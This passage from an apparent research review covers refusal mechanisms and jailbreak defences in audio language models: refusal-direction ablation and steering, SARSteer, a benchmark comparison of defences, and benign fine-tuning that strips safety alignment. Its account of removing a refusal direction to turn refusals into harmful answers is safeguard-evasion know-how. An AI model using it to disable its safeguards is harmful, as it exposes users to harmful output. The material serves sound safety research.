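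Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, show that a direction computed from speech can make a model more or less inclined to refuse. They measured how much a model favours typical first words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction that points from harmless to harmful requests lowered this margin by 7.10, from an average of 6.85 to slightly below zero. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised the margin by 7.24. A direction computed from the same requests as text had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as the one computed from speech.

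Part of this effect may come from phrasing, because the harmful requests were natural commands and the harmless ones followed templates. When the harmless requests were phrased more naturally, the drop shrank from 7.10 to 1.79.

SARSteer takes its vector from text but leaves the recording in place. Lin and colleagues run the model on harmful recordings with and without the added sentence "I cannot assist with that." They average the difference between the hidden states to get a vector $v$. Since $v$ alone would also cause refusals of harmless requests, they find the ten directions along which the states for 100 harmless requests vary most. If these directions are the columns of $U$, the final vector is

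$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,v$$

For example, if $v$ were (3, 4) and harmless requests varied only along the first coordinate, SARSteer would keep (0, 4). SARSteer adds a small multiple of the remaining vector to the hidden states as the model generates its response.

SARSteer reduced attack success on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 10.8%. The balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones not refused, rose from 70.2% to about 80%. A safety prompt called FSD stopped nearly as many attacks but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.6% to 63.6%. SARSteer reduced attack success less on newer models, from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 7.2% to 5.2% on Qwen3-Omni. Both models refused less than 2% of harmless requests.

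### A later comparison on one model

Luo and colleagues conclude in their survey that defences for audio models lag well behind attacks. A comparison on Qwen2-Audio by Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, supports this view. It includes a fine-tuning method (RRS) that Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, had found to increase over-refusal by only 0.88% on average. The first three columns give the share of unsafe answers on three benchmarks of audio jailbreaks, and the last gives the change in over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest:

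| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | (36.8% of requests) |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 points |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 points |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

ALMGuard gave no protection here, and SARSteer made the model refuse most harmless requests. The choice of harmless requests may explain much of SARSteer's result. Those in XSTest contain alarming words, whereas Lin and colleagues had tested SARSteer on requests with the harmful element removed, such as one for an official bank statement instead of a fake one.

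The comparison covers only one model and comes from the developers of a rival method. They retrained the other defences on their own data, which may not have suited those defences. AEGIS has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack.

### Causal evidence on audio positions

AEGIS reads the hidden state at the final token in a middle layer. If that state indicates a risk, it activates extra trained weights in later layers to make refusal more likely. Liao and colleagues chose this design because probes at the final token could still distinguish harmful recordings from harmless ones even when a jailbreak had succeeded and the model showed almost no tendency to refuse.

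*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes a similar gap after training on harmless recordings. In one case, this training raised Kimi-Audio's share of harmful answers from under 5% to 87%. The paper reports that the model still detected harm but that the training had suppressed refusal in the late layers. Both findings concern layers, and neither shows which part of a recording triggers a refusal.

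The experiments by Foo and Lee don't show this either, because they removed the refusal direction at every position at once. Across five audio models, the largest effects came from the middle and later layers of the language model. Removing a similar direction where the audio enters the language model had little effect. The audio still matters, since blanking the audio encoder's output lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal margin by 4.7. The first-word margin also didn't reliably predict behaviour. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's, although the margin fell by a similar amount in both models.

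Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, traced other kinds of information position by position. They used questions about properties such as a speaker's gender or emotion, replaced the recordings with silence, and then restored hidden states from the original run one text token at a time. They did not restore individual audio tokens. Restoring the final token recovered the answer best, and in some cases the tokens that named the possible answers also had an effect in the middle layers.

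*Beyond Text Following* (2026) reports that copying states at the audio positions had no effect on the answer. But both runs used the same recording, so the copying served only as a control, much like copying the state at "How to make a" between the bomb and cake questions. *SPIRIT* (2025) uses patching to defend speech models, but it selects noise-sensitive neurons rather than positions.

There is therefore less causal evidence for audio than for text or images. None of these studies traces a refusal to particular moments in a recording. A researcher could try to do so with two versions of the voice message, one with "my neighbour's house" and one with "my mother's house". If a model refused only the first, the researcher could copy the hidden states at the differing word from one run to the other, then do the same for an equal number of audio tokens elsewhere for comparison.

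The two words would need to be the same length, or the later audio tokens would be misaligned. An audio encoder could also spread information about the word to neighbouring tokens before the language model processes them. Gemma 4 12B would be a good model for a first test because it has no audio encoder.
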